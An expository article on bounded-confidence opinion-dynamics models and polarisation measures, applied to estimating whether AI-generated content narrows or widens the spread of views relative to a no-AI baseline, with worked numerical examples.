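# Using bounded-confidence models to measure whether AI-generated content narrows or widens the range of views in a population

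## Opinions as numbers and the idea of a confidence threshold

Bounded-confidence models are mathematical models of how opinions change in a group whose members consider only views fairly close to their own. They belong to opinion dynamics, the study of how individual and public opinion develop as people influence one another. Researchers built the first ones around 2000 to explain how people who talk to each other constantly can still end up in separate camps. Chatbots, writing assistants and automated accounts now take part in those conversations, and a model that specifies who listens to whom is one way to work out whether these tools draw a population's opinions together or push them apart.

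### From a view to a number

The models treat an opinion as a number. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) list the usual formats in *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field. A yes-or-no vote gives 1 or 0. A five-point survey scale running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" gives −2 to +2. The European Social Survey uses a card numbered 0 to 10, where 0 means that European unification has already gone too far and 10 means that it should go further. Theorists mostly prefer a continuous scale from 0 to 1, and bounded survey scales convert to it easily, so a 7 on the card becomes 0.7. The distance between two people is then the difference between their numbers.

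Representing an opinion as a number leaves out a lot. Two people at 0.7 may have quite different reasons for their views, and Starnini and colleagues concede that traditional models have rarely dealt with opinions expressed as text. People may also state a stronger view than they hold in order to bargain, or a milder one because the subject is taboo, so one person can have both a private number and a public one.

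The distribution of opinion is the share of the population at each point on the scale. The average is a poor summary of it. A town where everyone is at 0.5 has the same average as a town where half the people are at 0 and half are at 1. The models track everyone's opinion at once because agreement and division depend on the whole distribution.

### Why averaging ends in agreement

The oldest models rest on a simple idea: people move towards the views they hear. The social psychologist John French gave it a mathematical form in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot a more general one in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them, their own included:

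$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

Here x_i(t) is the opinion of person i in round t, and w_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j. No weight is negative, and the weights each person gives add up to 1.

Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, illustrate the rule with three people in a row. The person in the middle hears both neighbours, the two at the ends hear only the middle, and each gives equal weight to their own opinion and every opinion they hear. If they start at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, they move to 0.15, 0.4 and 0.55 after one round and to roughly 0.28, 0.37 and 0.48 after two. The gap between the two ends halves every round, and all three approach about 0.37, even though the two at the ends never hear each other. That final value is a weighted average of the starting opinions, in which the middle person's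 counts for three sevenths and each of the others' for two sevenths.

The same reasoning applies to a group of any size. An average can never lie outside the values that go into it, so the highest opinion in the group never rises and the lowest never falls. Whether the gap closes completely depends on who hears whom. Proskurnikov and Tempo state that, if everyone gives some weight to their own view, the group reaches agreement from every possible starting point if and only if at least one person's influence reaches everyone else, directly or through a chain of others. The assumption about people's own views rules out oddities such as two people swapping opinions for ever. The sizes of the weights affect how long agreement takes and which opinion the group settles on, but not whether it agrees. The condition is so weak that it is hard to see how it could fail in any country with ordinary chains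 of acquaintance.

### Abelson's puzzle

Countries remain divided, although the averaging model predicts universal agreement. The psychologist Robert Abelson had found the same prediction in a continuous-time version of the model. In 1964, in a sentence the field still quotes, he wondered "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome" (a distribution with two peaks) that studies of divided communities kept reporting. *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022) recalls that the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked much the same question in 1997: if contact makes people more alike, why do their differences not eventually vanish?

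Disagreement does not last in a model just because people give less weight to views further from their own. Abelson had already considered influence that varies with the opinions involved, and Proskurnikov and Tempo report that a connected group still ends in agreement as long as this influence varies continuously and never drops to zero. Weak influence only delays agreement. For disagreement to last, something has to stop the influence altogether or continually counteract it.

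Consensus can fail if the network splits into groups that have no contact with each other, or if some people never change their views. For example, if two stubborn people hold different views, a third who listens to both equally ends up halfway between them. Michael Taylor showed in 1968 that fixed outside sources, such as mass media, typically prevent consensus too, and each source is mathematically equivalent to a stubborn person. An AI system that gave everyone the same settled answer could be modeled the same way.

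People might also give less weight to others' views over time. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) considers two people, one of whom never moves while the other listens less and less. Whether they come to agree depends on how fast the listener's weight on the other's view shrinks. If it shrinks as 1/t, where t is the number of the round, they do, but if it shrinks as 1/t², the listener covers only half the distance between them.

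### Two answers: a threshold and an anchor

Bounded-confidence models are named after a cut-off called the confidence threshold, written ε. Each person takes another's opinion into account only if it differs from their own by no more than ε, and gives zero weight to opinions further away.

Suppose the three people in a row, again starting at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, each have a threshold of 0.3. The first two are close enough to influence each other, and they settle at 0.15. The third is 0.7 away from their only neighbour, so they ignore that neighbour and stay at 0.9. The group now splits, even though the people, their seats and the way they average opinions are the same as before.

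A cluster is a group of people who end with the same or nearly the same opinion. A final state with one cluster is called consensus, one with two is polarisation, and one with more than two is fragmentation. Hegselmann and Krause use "fragmentation" for the general case and treat the other two as special instances of it. This definition of polarisation does not depend on how far apart the two clusters are or whether they are equal in size. Other disciplines use the word differently. In psychology, for example, group polarisation means that everyone in a discussion moves towards the same extreme, which could end in consensus.

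The model has two standard versions. In one, everyone averages at once, and in the other, people meet in random pairs. In both, who influences whom depends on people's opinions. Two people can therefore stop influencing each other as their opinions drift apart, or start when somebody in between draws them closer. This dependence makes the mathematics hard, so Hegselmann and Krause relied largely on computer simulation.

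The threshold is a crude model of psychology, since nobody considers a view at a distance of 0.29 but ignores one at 0.31. Still, it is meant to capture familiar behaviour. Starnini and colleagues connect it with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, and with people's preference for the company of others like themselves.

The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen answered Abelson differently. In their model people go on listening to everyone they are connected to, however distant the view, but they never quite let go of where they started:

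$$x_i(t+1) = g_i\, x_i(0) + (1-g_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

The number g_i, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly person i is attached to their first opinion. At 0 the model is plain averaging, and at 1 the person never moves. Hegselmann and Krause reproduce an example with four people who start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 on a longer scale. The third person listens to nobody, and under plain averaging would eventually bring everyone to 75. With the attachments in place, the four settle at about 60, 60, 75 and 75, much closer than they started but still divided. Full agreement requires that everyone with any attachment started with the same opinion, which hardly ever happens. Experiments on small and medium-sized groups provide some evidence for the model.

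The Friedkin-Johnsen model and bounded-confidence models both produce lasting disagreement, so one snapshot of a divided population cannot show which is at work. They differ in how the group responds to a temporary disturbance, such as a campaign that pushes everyone towards the middle for a month. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, people's initial opinions continue to influence them, so after the campaign the group drifts back to where it would have settled anyway (provided everyone is attached to an initial opinion or is influenced, directly or through others, by someone who is). In a bounded-confidence model, the campaign may bring people within each other's thresholds who were previously too far apart. They keep averaging their opinions after it ends, so two camps can merge permanently. Researchers measuring the effect of an AI system need to know which response to expect, because the effect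 fades after people stop using the system in the first case but may last in the second.

### How AI-generated content gets into the exchange

AI-generated content reaches people most visibly through chatbot answers. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents worldwide use chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, though only 1% call AI their main source. Use is higher among people who place themselves at the far left (16%) or far right (15%), apparently because they follow the news more closely. About half of American adults use chatbots, but Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, a Pew Research Center survey from October, found only 8% using them for information about the midterms. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them whether a source is reliable,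 and the answer could change whom a person listens to without first changing what they think.

Writing suggestions are less conspicuous, but an assistant that completes sentences can change the writer's views as well as the text. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* carries the abstract of two experiments in which people wrote about social issues with an assistant that favoured one side. Surveys afterwards showed that their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which also raises the concern that many people may be using the same biased model.

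When AI edits a post, the writer's opinion can stay the same while the opinion that reaches others shifts. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies this effect, defining distortion by how readers perceive a writer and the writer's views rather than by changes in the wording. In a bounded-confidence model, a person with an opinion of 0.7 might appear to everyone else to be at 0.6. Because people in the model respond only to opinions within their confidence threshold, this shift could determine whether the post influences some of them.

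AI also adds voices to the exchange through comments and pages that it writes more or less entirely. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, searched 51 communities on the discussion site Reddit for machine-generated text from 2022 to 2024. They found little overall, with peaks of up to 9% in some communities in some months, and never more than 1.28% of comments in the main politics forum. These figures are deliberately conservative, cover only fairly long texts, and are now old. Readers voted on machine-written comments much as they did on human ones. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of the web pages an indexing program can reach contained text that AI had written or edited, and that this share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was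 lowest on the most central sites (11.6%) and highest on the most obscure (27.5%), so among the pages people actually read it could be well below a quarter.

### Varied content and varied opinions

People will not necessarily come to think alike because chatbots all write alike, and their views can still converge when chatbot output is diverse.

The variety of AI-generated content does not by itself determine whether opinions narrow or widen. If an AI system shows every user the same wide selection of arguments, spread evenly from 0 to 1, people who simply average what they read will all drift towards 0.5, and their opinions will narrow. If it instead gives everyone the same message at 0.5, and people have a confidence threshold of 0.2, only those between 0.3 and 0.7 will move. They will gather in the middle while those further out are unaffected, so a population that was evenly spread may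 end up with a dense centre and a separate group on either side. If some readers react against the message, a response that Starnini and colleagues list under "distancing", it could even drive opinions further apart. A chatbot that repeated each person's own view back to them would produce output as varied as its users' opinions and change none of them.

Comparing an AI system's answers measures how varied its content is, but measuring how varied a population's opinions are requires studying people over time, since their views can draw together or drift apart for reasons unrelated to AI. The questions are whether AI-generated content leaves those opinions closer together or further apart than they would have been without it, and whether bounded-confidence models can help measure the difference.

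## What counts as a narrower or wider range of views

Suppose 100 people place their views on a question on a scale from 0 to 1, with 20 people each at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Some years later, 50 are at 0.15 and 50 are at 0.85. They now hold two positions instead of five, and nobody is at the ends or in the middle of the scale. It is unclear whether the population's views have narrowed or widened, and the standard measures give conflicting results.

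*Disambiguation of social polarization concepts and measures* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes nine things that researchers have meant by "polarisation". Four concern the population as a whole: the distance between its two most extreme members, people's typical distance from the average, how much of the scale people occupy, and how many empty stretches the scale contains. The other five concern groups: how many there are, how cleanly they separate, how far apart their averages are, how closely the members of each agree, and how equal the groups are in size. For any two of the nine, a change in views can increase one without increasing the other. Two researchers can therefore draw opposite conclusions about polarisation from the same survey without either making a mistake. *Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues) uses the same distinctions to compare the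 results of the main families of opinion models.

### Range and standard deviation

The simplest measure is the range, the highest opinion minus the lowest:

$$\text{range} = \max_i x_i - \min_i x_i$$

The range is the distance between the lowest and highest opinions, so it depends only on the two people who hold them. On a scale from 0 to 1, if 99 people agree at 0 and one person moves to 1, the range is as wide as it can be. In a large survey, nearly every answer gets chosen by someone, so the range barely changes even when most people's opinions shift. The range is most useful when data are sparse.

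The standard deviation takes everyone into account:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

Here N is the number of people and x̄ is their average opinion. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation runs from 0, when everybody agrees, to 0.5, when half the people are at each end. An even spread over the whole scale gives about 0.29, which Starnini and colleagues suggest as a rough dividing line between consensus and polarisation.

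The standard deviation does not show whether people form groups. Suppose 100 people are split into four groups of 25, at 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. If the two lower groups merge at 0.15 and the two upper ones at 0.85, most observers would say that two camps have formed, yet the standard deviation falls from 0.381 to 0.35. Lee and Sobel (2024), in *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index*, make this objection to the variance (the square of the standard deviation), which public-opinion researchers often use to measure polarisation. The variance falls when people on one side of the centre move closer to their own average, although tighter camps are part of what most people mean by polarisation.

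### Counting clusters and positions

Counting clusters measures groups directly, but it requires a rule for where one cluster stops and the next begins. Bramson and colleagues count the peaks in a histogram, and their results show that a small shift in answers can change the count. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, respondents place themselves on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. In 1996 the share choosing "conservative" rose from 16.3% to 18.4%, overtaking the share choosing "slightly conservative" (16.7%) and creating a new peak, which counted as a new group. About half of the increase matched a fall in the share choosing "extremely conservative", so measured fragmentation rose partly because one of the most extreme answers had become less common.

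Clusters are easier to find in a simulation, where their members end up with almost identical opinions. But Starnini and colleagues warn that even in simulations, small groups left between the large ones make it unclear what to count. Simply counting clusters also gives a group of two people the same weight as a group of 98.

The effective number of positions takes size into account:

$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

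Here p_k is the share of people at position k. The expression in brackets is the Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain one would be about a randomly chosen person's position. The measure comes from ecology. Jost argues in *Entropy and diversity* that raw entropy is not a diversity, and that researchers should convert it into an effective number of species, which is the number of equally common species that would give the same entropy. Five equally popular positions give an effective number of 5. If 98 people hold one position and two hold another, the plain count is 2 but the effective number is 1.10.

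Starnini and colleagues give a different formula, 1/Σp_k², which political scientists use to calculate the effective number of parties in an election. For a split of 98 to two, it gives 1.04, because squaring the shares makes small groups count for less. Jost and González-Oreja write in *Midiendo la diversidad biológica* that the exponential of the entropy is the only measure in this family that weights each species exactly by its share. That makes it the better choice for studying whether AI-generated content might crowd out minority positions.

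The effective number does not depend on how far apart the groups are. It is 2 for two equal groups at 0.49 and 0.51, and also for two equal groups at 0 and 1. On a slider with 101 settings, people at 50 and 51 count as holding different positions unless the researcher sorts the answers into wider bins. The result then depends on the bins, so it is safest to choose them before looking at the data.

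### Measuring division into camps

The bimodality coefficient is meant to detect distributions with more than one peak:

$$b = \frac{\gamma^2+1}{\kappa}$$

The skewness γ measures how lopsided the distribution is. The kurtosis κ is high when most people are near the average and a few are far away, and low when people form two groups on either side of it. An even spread gives a bimodality coefficient of about 0.55, and researchers take higher values as evidence of two or more peaks. Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Polarization*, tested the coefficient on artificial data and found that it often indicated strong bimodality when the distribution had a single peak at one end of the scale and a long tail.

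A more basic defect is that the coefficient equals 1, its maximum, whenever people hold exactly two positions, regardless of the distance between them and the sizes of the groups. A population with 99 people at 0.5 and one at 0.6 gets the same score as a population split evenly between 0 and 1. The first population is one person short of consensus and should not be scored as maximally polarised, so the coefficient is a poor tool for judging whether AI has brought people together.

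The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed a better-founded index in 1994. It assumes that people identify with those who share their position and feel alienated from those who do not. In the version that Starnini and colleagues give, on a scale from 0 to 1, it is

$$P_\alpha = 2^{1+\alpha}\sum_{k,l} p_k^{1+\alpha}\,p_l\,|x_k-x_l|$$

The larger α is, the more extra weight the index gives to big groups. At α = 0, the index is twice the average distance between two randomly chosen people. The limit for α is about 1.6, because above that the index violates one of Esteban and Ray's axioms.

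The index treats people at 0 and people at 0.1 as separate groups, which can lead to odd results. In *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025) start with three equal groups, two at the extremes and one in the centre, and move the central group to positions just beside the extremes. This empties the middle, so polarisation ought to rise. But if half of the central group goes to 0.1 and half to 0.9, the index at α = 1 falls from 0.59 to 0.55, because the people who moved count as two small extra groups instead of adding to the groups next to them. They recommend an index that uses the square of the distance, which rises when the central group moves this way. Sorting nearby positions into one bin would also help.

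Some evidence suggests that a moderate α fits expert intuition better than a high one, although it covers only 15 invented distributions. In an earlier study, 60 polarisation researchers rated these distributions. Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, compared the researchers' ranking with those produced by several measures, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical. The Esteban-Ray index scored about 0.89 at α = 0.8 but only 0.52 at α = 1.6. Aranda and colleagues' measure also reached 0.89, although they chose its settings by searching for the best match with these ratings.

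### The distance between two distributions

The measures so far describe one population at a time. If everyone's opinion moved up by 0.2, none of them would change (as long as nobody hit the end of the scale). The Wasserstein distance compares two distributions directly. It is the smallest average distance that people would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two populations of the same size, one lines up the opinions in each from lowest to highest and averages the gaps:

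$$W_1(P,Q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |x_{(i)}-y_{(i)}|$$

Of the 100 people described at the start of this section, the 40 at the two ends move by 0.15, the 40 at 0.25 and 0.75 move by 0.10, and the 20 in the middle split up and move by 0.35. The Wasserstein distance is 0.17.

Lee and Sobel prefer this measure to several better-known ones because it depends on how far people move. The total variation distance, for instance, depends only on how much two distributions overlap. The two distributions in the example share no positions, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, and it would still be 1 if everybody had moved by only 0.01.

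The Wasserstein distance has no sign, so by itself it doesn't show whether views have narrowed or widened. It is also zero if people only swap views with each other. One way to give it a direction is to compare each population with a fixed reference. Aranda and colleagues use the nearest consensus, while Lee and Sobel use a population split between the two ends of the scale. Aranda and colleagues prove that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a population's distances from the nearest consensus and from an even split between the ends always add up to 0.5, so moving away from consensus is the same as moving towards maximal polarisation.

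This holds when each move is weighted in proportion to its distance. Lee and Sobel also calculated a version that squares the distances, and the choice can change the results. They applied both versions to a survey in 11 countries on whether COVID-19 vaccination should be compulsory. France came out more polarised than China with plain distances but less polarised with squared ones.

### The example again

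The table gives each measure for the 100 people before and after they form two camps.

| Measure | Five positions | Two camps |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Standard deviation | 0.354 | 0.350 |
| Effective number of positions | 5 | 2 |
| Bimodality coefficient | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Esteban-Ray index, α = 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Esteban-Ray index, α = 1 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Wasserstein distance to the nearest consensus | 0.30 | 0.35 |

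The standard deviation falls by only about 1%, because the people who leave the ends of the scale lower it slightly more than everyone else raises it by moving away from the centre. Someone who looked only at the standard deviation would conclude that nothing had happened. The Esteban-Ray index either falls or more than doubles, depending on α.

The two populations also develop differently. Suppose everyone has a confidence threshold of 0.3 and repeatedly moves to the average of all opinions within it. The people at five positions reach consensus at 0.5 after five rounds, because each position is close enough to the next to influence it. The two camps are 0.7 apart, so they never influence each other. In a bounded-confidence model, then, whether a divided population can still reach consensus depends on the intermediate positions, but losing them barely changes the standard deviation.

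Starnini and colleagues doubt that any single number will be enough. A reasonable minimum is to report the standard deviation to measure distance and the effective number to measure variety, alongside the histogram. If the two measures give conflicting results, an index of division such as Esteban and Ray's can help explain why, provided the researcher chose α in advance.

### The no-AI baseline

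Opinions also change without AI. From 1972 to 2008, the American National Election Studies asked people to place their views on a scale from 1 (women should have an equal role with men in running business, industry and government) to 7 (women's place is in the home). Bramson and colleagues report that the average answer moved from 3.92 to 1.98, and that the distribution went from three sizeable groups to a single peak at 1. If researchers only compared opinions before and after a chatbot's launch, they would attribute changes like this to the chatbot even if it had no effect.

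In bounded-confidence models, people keep averaging their opinions with other people's whether or not an AI source is present. Without one, the range of opinions can never grow, and opinions usually end up closer together than they began. A before-and-after comparison would therefore make an AI source appear to narrow opinions even if it had no effect.

The right comparison is with the no-AI baseline, the distribution that the same population would have reached over the same time without the AI system. If M is any of the measures above, the effect of the system by time T is

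$$\Delta_M = M(P_T^{\text{AI}}) - M(P_T^{\text{no AI}})$$

Suppose the standard deviation of views starts at 0.354 and falls to 0.30 with an AI system in use, but would have fallen to 0.25 without it. The system's effect is +0.05, because it kept views further apart than they would otherwise have been. Comparing only the starting and final values would wrongly suggest that the system narrowed the range. When views are moving apart, the same comparison can make a system that slows the process look like its cause. The Wasserstein distance between the two final distributions is also worth calculating, since two populations can differ even when M is the same for both.

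Nobody can observe the same population both with and without AI. A researcher can approximate this comparison in a simulation by running the model twice with the same people, starting opinions and random meetings, but removing the AI source from one run. In the real world, the baseline has to come from a comparison group, ideally one formed by random assignment. If members of that group talk to people who use the AI system, some of its influence reaches them too, and the measured effect will probably be too small. Assigning whole communities instead of individuals reduces this problem but does not remove it, because people in different communities also talk to each other.

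The measured effect of AI also depends on what people do without it. Someone without a chatbot may use a search engine, ask a relative or not look for an answer at all. These alternatives have their own effects on opinion, so researchers need to state what their comparison group had access to.

### Whether wider is better

Measuring a change in the range of views does not show whether the change is good or bad. In a review of research on polarisation in the United States, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) asks whether polarisation should be "solved or tolerated" and notes that philanthropists disagree. Some call for pluralism and civility, while others regard polarisation as a by-product of change towards a more just society.

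One argument for variety is that it helps groups correct their errors. For a question with a correct answer θ, an exact identity connects the error of the group's average with the spread:

$$(\bar x-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2 - \sigma^2$$

The squared error of a group's average opinion equals the average squared error of its members minus the square of the standard deviation of their opinions. If two groups have equally accurate members, the group with more varied opinions has the more accurate average, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

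Widening the range of opinions does not necessarily improve them. Adding wild guesses in both directions increases the individual errors and the spread by the same amount, so the average gets no better. The average benefits when people make different mistakes, because those mistakes can cancel. An AI system that pushed everyone 0.1 in the same wrong direction would add error that does not cancel, while leaving the standard deviation unchanged. The shift would show up as a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 from the no-AI baseline.

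Another argument is that some minority views turn out to be right, which is harder to discover if nobody holds them any more. Most measures change little when such a view disappears. If 95 people are at 0.5 and five are at 0.9, and the five then join the majority, the standard deviation drops only from 0.087 to 0 and the effective number from 1.22 to 1. Anyone who cares about minority views should also track the share of the scale that people occupy, which Bramson and colleagues call coverage, perhaps with a minimum group size so that one person's mistake with a slider does not count as a separate view.

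Variety also matters for legitimacy. Agreement on how to live together carries weight partly because people considered the alternatives before reaching it. If a few widely used AI systems steered a population to the same view on the death penalty, the resulting majority would be weaker evidence of what citizens want, even if everyone in it sincerely held the view. The same objection applies to a system that drove people apart, so it is an argument against large effects that people did not choose, whether they narrow or widen the range of views.

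Matters of fact are different. If a vaccine prevents severe illness, a population that agrees it does is better off than one spread evenly between believing and denying it, because people act on what they believe. Shared facts also make disagreements about values easier to handle, since the parties can tell what they disagree about. It would be wrong to penalise an AI system for narrowing opinion about whether the vaccine works by persuading people of the truth. The argument from error correction still applies to some extent, because experts are sometimes wrong, but it is a stronger reason to keep people willing to look at new evidence than to keep the range of views wide.

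### Different measures for facts and values

For a factual question, the natural measure is the average distance from the best-supported answer θ:

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |x_i-\theta|$$

The average distance from θ is the Wasserstein distance between the population and a consensus at θ. It can differ sharply from the spread. Suppose the scale shows how likely people think a statement is to be true, and the statement is true, so that θ = 1. The average distance from the truth is 0.5 for the 100 people at five positions, for the two camps at 0.15 and 0.85, and for a population in which everyone has settled on 0.5. Their standard deviations are 0.354, 0.35 and 0. An AI system that moved the first population to the last would produce complete agreement without bringing people any closer to the truth on average.

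θ should reflect any uncertainty in the evidence. If the evidence supports a probability of about 0.7, someone who is certain is also mistaken, and a fair measure might count any answer between 0.6 and 0.8 as correct. If experts disagree about the evidence, no single θ is defensible, and distance from the truth is the wrong measure.

A question of value has no correct answer θ, but a researcher can still measure how far the distribution of views has moved from the no-AI baseline, and whether it has lost positions or split into camps. Whether the change is good or bad needs a separate argument. For example, American opinion on women's roles narrowed, and few people would want to reverse that change.

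Many survey questions mix matters of fact with matters of value. Whether vaccination should be compulsory depends partly on how well the vaccine prevents transmission and partly on how much compulsion a person thinks a government may use. A narrower range of opinions on the combined question could mean that people had learned something about transmission, or that they had moved towards the view of government power expressed in the chatbot's answers. If a survey asks about the two parts separately, researchers can judge the factual answers by their distance from the evidence and compare the answers about compulsion with the baseline. Someone must still decide which parts are factual, and the company whose system is being tested should not make that decision alone.

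## The Hegselmann-Krause and Deffuant models and what they predict

Both standard bounded-confidence models start with N people who hold opinions between 0 and 1 and share one confidence threshold ε. In the Hegselmann-Krause model, everyone simultaneously moves to the average of all opinions within ε of their own. In the Deffuant model, two random people meet, and if their opinions are within ε of each other, each moves part of the way towards the other. Two groups developed these models independently around 2000. The mathematician Ulrich Krause extended older work on how panels of experts reach agreement, and the philosopher Rainer Hegselmann explored the result in simulations. Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and their colleagues were interested in how European farmers adopt environmentally friendly practices.

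### The two update rules

In the Hegselmann-Krause model, the opinion of person i in the next round is

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|I_i(t)|}\sum_{j \in I_i(t)} x_j(t), \qquad I_i(t) = \{\, j : |x_j(t)-x_i(t)| \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here x_i(t) is person i's opinion in round t, I_i(t) is the set of people, including person i, whose opinions lie within ε of x_i(t), and |I_i(t)| is the number of people in that set. Everyone in the set counts equally, so a person with four others in reach gives their own opinion a weight of one fifth. The rule has no randomness, so the starting opinions and the threshold determine all later opinions.

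In the Deffuant model, each step begins with a random choice of two people, i and j. If their opinions differ by less than ε, both change:

$$x_i(t+1) = (1-\mu)\,x_i(t) + \mu\,x_j(t)$$

Swapping i and j in this formula gives person j's new opinion. In the Deffuant model, two people meet at a time and move toward each other only if their opinions differ by less than a threshold. Everyone else keeps their opinion. The step size μ, between 0 and 0.5, is the share of the distance between the two people that each of them covers. If the threshold is 0.3 and they start at 0.4 and 0.6, they both end at 0.5 when μ = 0.5, and they move to 0.42 and 0.58 when μ = 0.1. Each meeting in which they move multiplies the distance between them by 1 − 2μ.

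One person moves up by exactly as much as the other moves down, so a meeting doesn't change the pair's average or the population's. It also lowers the population's variance by 2μ(1−μ)d²/N, where d is the distance between the two people before they met. In the Deffuant model with a common threshold, conversation therefore can't widen the spread or shift the average, so any shift in the average must come from something outside the model.

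In the Hegselmann-Krause model, the average opinion can change without outside influence. Take four people at 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.4 with a threshold of 0.2. Their average starts at 0.15, but after three rounds they agree on 0.14. Lorenz (2007) notes in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* that the average stays the same if the starting opinions are symmetric around it. If real people behave more like the Hegselmann-Krause model, a small drift in their average opinion is therefore weak evidence of outside influence.

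The two rules suit different situations. Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues observe in *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics* that simultaneous averaging, as in the Hegselmann-Krause model, implicitly describes a series of meetings among experts, who all hear one another before anyone revises an estimate. It could also describe someone who reads many posts before changing their mind. The Deffuant model's random pairs are closer to private conversation. A Hegselmann-Krause round updates everybody, but a Deffuant step involves only two people, so a population of 1,000 needs 500 steps to give each person one meeting on average.

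### Six people with a threshold of 0.2

Six people, A to F, start with opinions of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule with ε = 0.2. At the start, neighbouring opinions are just close enough for the people who hold them to influence each other, so a chain of contacts links A to F.

| Round | A | B | C | D | E | F | Distance from C to D | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
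| 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.342 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.294 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.233 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.767 | 0.850 | 0.200 | 0.261 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 0.261 | 0.411 | 0.589 | 0.739 | 0.808 | 0.178 | 0.231 |
| 4 | 0.226 | 0.288 | 0.420 | 0.580 | 0.712 | 0.774 | 0.159 | 0.205 |
| 5 | 0.312 | 0.312 | 0.379 | 0.621 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.243 | 0.169 |
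| 6 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.666 | 0.666 | 0.666 | 0.332 | 0.166 |

In the first round only A and F move. A hears nobody lower, so it can only move up. B stays where it is because A and C are equally far away on either side and cancel out. In the second round A is closer to B than C is, so B also moves up, and C follows in the third round. On the right-hand side, F, E and D move down in the same sequence.

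For four rounds, everyone who moves goes towards the centre, and C and D come within 0.159 of each other. A also gets closer to C, and after the fourth round they are only 0.194 apart, so in the fifth round C hears A for the first time. C now has two people below and one above, and falls from 0.420 to 0.379. D rises by the same amount on the other side. This leaves C and D 0.243 apart, beyond the threshold, and the chain breaks. In the sixth round each group of three settles on its own average, although an observer after the fourth round would probably have forecast consensus.

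The group splits because C gains a neighbour. If C and D had still averaged only with their original neighbours in the fifth round, they would have moved to 0.429 and 0.571 and stayed within range of each other. If all six had kept their original neighbours permanently, they would have agreed on 0.5, since plain averaging on a connected network always leads to agreement.

Hegselmann and Krause found the same sequence with 50 evenly spaced people and the same threshold. People at the ends have neighbours on only one side, so they move inwards. Opinions then become denser some way in from each end, and the dense regions pull in people from the sparser middle. People at the centre are the last to move and make the largest jumps. That population also splits in the sixth period.

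The number of people matters too. In *The Hegselmann-Krause dynamics for equally spaced agents*, Hegarty and Wedin (2014) prove what happens to any number of people spaced exactly one threshold apart. Every five rounds, three people break away at each end, and they merge one round later. This continues until fewer than six are left in the middle, and those agree. Five people spaced this way therefore reach consensus, while six form two clusters of three. With 100 people there are 32 clusters of three and one of four. (Anyone repeating the six-person calculation on a computer should work in units of 0.2. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic 0.8 − 0.6 comes out slightly above 0.2, and the program cuts the link between D and E before the first round.)

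For this group the no-AI baseline is a final standard deviation of 0.166, about half the starting value of 0.342.

### What mathematicians have proved

As in the example, people's opinions never overtake one another in any population with a common threshold. Of any two people, the one with the higher opinion averages a set of opinions that is at least as high overall, so their new opinion is at least as high too. The range of opinions also never grows, because an average can't fall outside the range of the values averaged.

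A split is permanent once two people who are next to each other on the scale are more than ε apart. Nobody on one side of the gap hears anybody on the other, so nobody can move beyond the range of opinions on their own side. The gap can widen but never close. This holds only for neighbours on the scale, although Hegselmann and Krause state it for any two people. A and C, for example, start 0.4 apart and later come within reach of each other because B links them.

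A temporary outside influence can therefore permanently split a group or merge two camps. If such an influence moved D up by a tenth at the wrong moment, it could open a gap that the group would never close by itself.

Hegselmann and Krause report that for up to four people, consensus follows if and only if no gap between neighboring starting opinions is wider than ε. With five people, a group can meet this condition and still not reach consensus. Nobody has found a comparably simple test for large groups, so in practice researchers run the model to see whether consensus forms.

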